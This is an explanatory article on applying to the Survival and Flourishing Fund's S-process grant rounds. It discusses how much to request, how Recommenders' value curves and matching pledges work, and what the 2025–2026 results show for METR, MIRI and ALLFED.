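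Applicants who followed Zvi's earlier advice to ask for enough money to stop fundraising for a while could now be worse off for it. By 2024 he also thought that much about AI might soon be settled and that donors should spend much more aggressively than in 2021. Wanting a reserve for a second year is probably a less persuasive reason for a large request than it used to be, at least to him.

Segmented curves made these judgments easy to act on. Zvi guessed that asking for more was still right on the margin, though less clearly than before, and he reported that doing so "definitely actively backfired" with at least one Recommender.

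### How much a larger request can gain or lose

The straight-line formula gives a rough estimate of how much a bad impression can reduce a grant. Suppose a Recommender values a charity's first dollar at twice the cut-off and treats the amount requested as the most the charity could usefully spend. Doubling the request then doubles the grant if nothing else changes. If the larger request also lowers the Recommender's opinion of the charity, the charity still gets more than it would have from the original request unless its first-dollar value falls by a third or more.

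A borderline charity can tolerate a much smaller fall in how the Recommender values it. If its first dollar is worth only 1.25 times the cut-off, an 11% fall in that value cancels the gain from doubling the request, and with a 20% fall it loses the whole grant. If the Recommender draws a segmented curve, they may also not extend it for a larger request, in which case the charity risks the same loss for no gain.

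More applicants were probably near the cut-off in 2024 than in 2021. Zvi had more than twice as many applications to consider, and they were better. He expected to run out of money before he had funded even the ones he was most enthusiastic about.

Several good organisations asked for more than an individual Recommender's entire budget, and some asked for a large share of the whole round's funding. Roughly $1 million depended on Zvi's decisions alone. He looked for applicants that other donors would find hard to understand. He placed less value on large contributions to applicants that could make a good case to other donors, but he still valued small contributions to them as endorsements.

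His main example was METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests the most advanced AI models. He thought its work was great, but so did donors outside the usual existential-risk circles, and its budget was rapidly outgrowing SFF's. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) also needed more than he had to give, and he thought other donors could easily understand its cause. Describing the upper tier better would not have addressed either concern, but an organisation in that position could explain which part of its plan other donors won't pay for.

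The case for still describing a large amount is that the budget is unpredictable. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by a main-track Recommender named Zach, explains that the total and each Recommender's share are settled only at the end. Recommenders therefore have to value amounts they may not be able to fund, and an applicant can lose money if the resulting curve stops too early.

*SFF is very suboptimal* describes a smart and experienced Recommender whose curves initially fell to zero at $1.7 million for every applicant. After Zach objected, this Recommender extended the curves for some applicants. A Recommender from the round, possibly the same one, replied that the figure made more sense in context. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* had estimated $10 million to $20 million for the six main-track Recommenders, or about $1.7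 million to $3.3 million each if split equally. Whatever the reason for the ceiling, an applicant that could use $3 million needed to explain why money beyond $1.7 million would still be useful.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how much it can matter to have room for more funding. It uses the Recommenders' curves to estimate what the round would have funded with another $5 million or $15 million. METR would have received a further $220,000 with the extra $5 million, or $1.21 million with the extra $15 million, on top of the $548,000 it was due. MIRI would have received only a further $30,000 or $160,000.

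The same list provides rare evidence of how much an applicant requested. SFF included an extra amount only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the applicant's base request. The Centre for AI Security and Access is listed with $30,000, so its base request was probably no more than about $300,000, or $350,000 if SFF rounded the figure down. The round had already recommended $325,000. The extra $30,000 would bring the total to $355,000, which is above both estimates, so some Recommenders apparently saw value in giving the centre more than its base request.

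Upper tiers matter much less when money is tight. Lightspeed Grants, which ran alongside SFF in 2023, received about 600 requests totalling around $150 million at the applicants' default amounts and $350 million at their maximums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $9.62 million in grants from that program, about 6% of the default total.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

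The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, after estimating $10 million to $20 million, and its 2026 main round exceeded its estimate by an even wider margin. Applicants who described only a small plan because the estimate was low may have received less than they could have.

The results also depend greatly on who evaluates the application. Nearly all of MIRI's 2025 recommendation came from the Freedom track, and only $46,000 came from the main track. Zvi was one of the three Freedom Recommenders, but it's unclear from the published figures whether he had changed his mind about large grants to MIRI. His track had far more money than SFF had estimated, which weakened one of his 2024 objections.

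The main track's low figure may also have had little to do with MIRI's application. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was one of the six main-track Recommenders. Recommenders disclose conflicts of interest, and the others can vote on whether a colleague should stand aside.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) also had very different results in 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 round, ALLFED received a recommendation for $30,000, less than the $40,000 it had already received as a speculation grant. It wasn't on the list of further opportunities, which suggests that it would have received less than $100,000 more if the round had distributed another $15 million. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $673,000 for ALLFED, including $562,000 from Dustin Moskovitz and a $92,000 matching pledge from Jaan Tallinn.

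| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Extra if the 2025 round had $15 million more | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $548,000 | $1,210,000 | $2,201,000 |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $160,000 | No entry of its own |
| ALLFED | $30,000 | Not listed | $673,000 |

More money alone doesn't explain ALLFED's increase, since the 2025 curves left so little room for it. The new Recommenders, the new Funder or a better application could each have caused it. MIRI's absence from the list is equally hard to interpret, because the list doesn't show whether MIRI applied.

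These results can't test the advice to ask for more, because SFF publishes the amounts it grants but not the amounts requested. If METR had asked for half as much in 2026, it might have received the same $2.2 million or much less.

SFF has better evidence in the numbers from its evaluations. Applicants must permit SFF to release these in anonymised form, but it doesn't appear to have published any. In a comment on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, someone who works on the S-process software offered to describe the interface but said they couldn't share real data. Anonymised curves would show how often Recommenders see value in very large grants. SFF would also have to release applicants' requests to show whether asking for more helps.

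### How much Recommenders can read

Recommenders were already short of time in 2024, when Zvi read most applications only once and compared the work to blitz chess. The process also included three or four three-hour meetings.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which develops the software, counted about 200 proposals in 2026, up from about 120 in 2025. The nominal time commitment was 30 hours, or nine minutes per proposal before any meetings. Zvi wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he had consistently spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more. Even with AI tools and extensive notes, he found it impossible to keep track of that many applications, and he thought the process was clearly breaking down.

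According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, Recommenders often worked from AI summaries because the applications were long. Zach thinks he read none in full. SFF also asked Recommenders to spend one hour glancing at the top of 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each. That allows 18 to 24 seconds per application, which is too little time to weigh a series of budgets.

Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFC, replied that Recommenders had to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50, and that they divided up the closer investigations. Thirty hours spread over 50 proposals would be 36 minutes each, leaving no time for skimming or meetings. So if an application passes the first look, one Recommender may read it closely while others still draw their curves from a summary.

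This is a strong argument for a short statement with explicit totals. A sentence such as "With $150,000 we keep two researchers; with $400,000 we also open a second office" is likely to appear in an AI summary, while an explanation spread over several pages of an attachment may be left out.

Tiers probably do little to get an applicant past the first look. Zvi was most confident when he had one signal very hard to fake, such as a trusted person on the project or excellent work he could check himself. He acknowledged this favours insiders and didn't know how to fix it. But once a Recommender is interested, tiers can affect how much money the applicant gets.

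A detailed budget can help at that stage, particularly if a Recommender calls with questions, but it can also count against the applicant. Zvi recalled that other Recommenders in 2024 focused heavily on salaries and other expenses and worried that they were too high, while he worried more that charities paid too little. An applicant with high salaries could explain in a sentence why the work needs them.

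Even a very short statement should also include how long the applicant's existing money will last and whether another large donor would probably cover the same costs. Zach thought Recommenders paid too little attention to both, partly because the software didn't make them obvious. He was especially concerned about displacing money from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation.

Applicants should also point out any cost that can't be divided, such as a new hire. The comment on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* explains that the tool never lets marginal value rise, so a curve can't show that half the cost of a hire would buy less than half the benefit.

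Ashkie defended the long application by arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort submissions, which would compete with careful ones for attention. He may be right, but the long application also leaves Recommenders with more text than they can read. He has since published an update on improvements to the tools and process for 2027, so this trade-off may change.

### Matching pledges and the value of the upper tier

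Since 2025, matching pledges have given applicants another reason to describe what they would do with more than SFF's own grant. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million recommended in the 2025 round. Beyond their speculation grants, METR and MIRI were offered only matching pledges, so they had to raise outside money to collect any of the pledged amount.

The boost that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives these applicants depends on how much the Recommenders value the outside donations. Suppose a charity would receive $100,000, all as a pledge that matches outside donations dollar for dollar, and a Recommender values each pledged dollar at 10. If the charity raises the full $100,000 and the Recommender values this second $100,000 at 8 per dollar, the total value rises from 1,000,000 to 1,800,000, a multiplier of 1.8.

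If the Recommender values the second $100,000 at only 1 per dollar, the multiplier is 1.1. If SFF expects the charity to raise only $50,000, the charity will have $100,000 in all, the same as with an ordinary grant, so it gets no boost. The boost depends on the charity having a believable use for the extra money and a believable plan to raise it.

A lower matching rate can increase the boost, but the charity then has to raise more outside money, and the Recommender has to see good uses for a larger total. At 25 cents per dollar raised, a charity needs $400,000 in donations to receive all of a $100,000 pledge, four times as much as at a rate of one to one, and the total comes to $500,000. SFF pays for partial success, but only once a charity has earned at least $10,000 in matching funds in a quarter.

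The boost may be less accurate in practice than the formula suggests. Zach believed that several Recommenders in 2026 had left the matching settings at their defaults, which might be systematically wrong, and that SFF explained the details only at the very end. SFF also matches donations promised before the pledge if the money arrives afterwards, so some of the outside money would have come anyway.

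*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a new funding platform that also uses the S-process but drops the automatic boost. Evaluators treat a proposed match as ordinary evidence about how much good a grant would do. The application has only four required sections, including one on what the applicant would do with funding. Applicants can still describe several tiers, and they can edit their answers after submitting if another donor pays for one.
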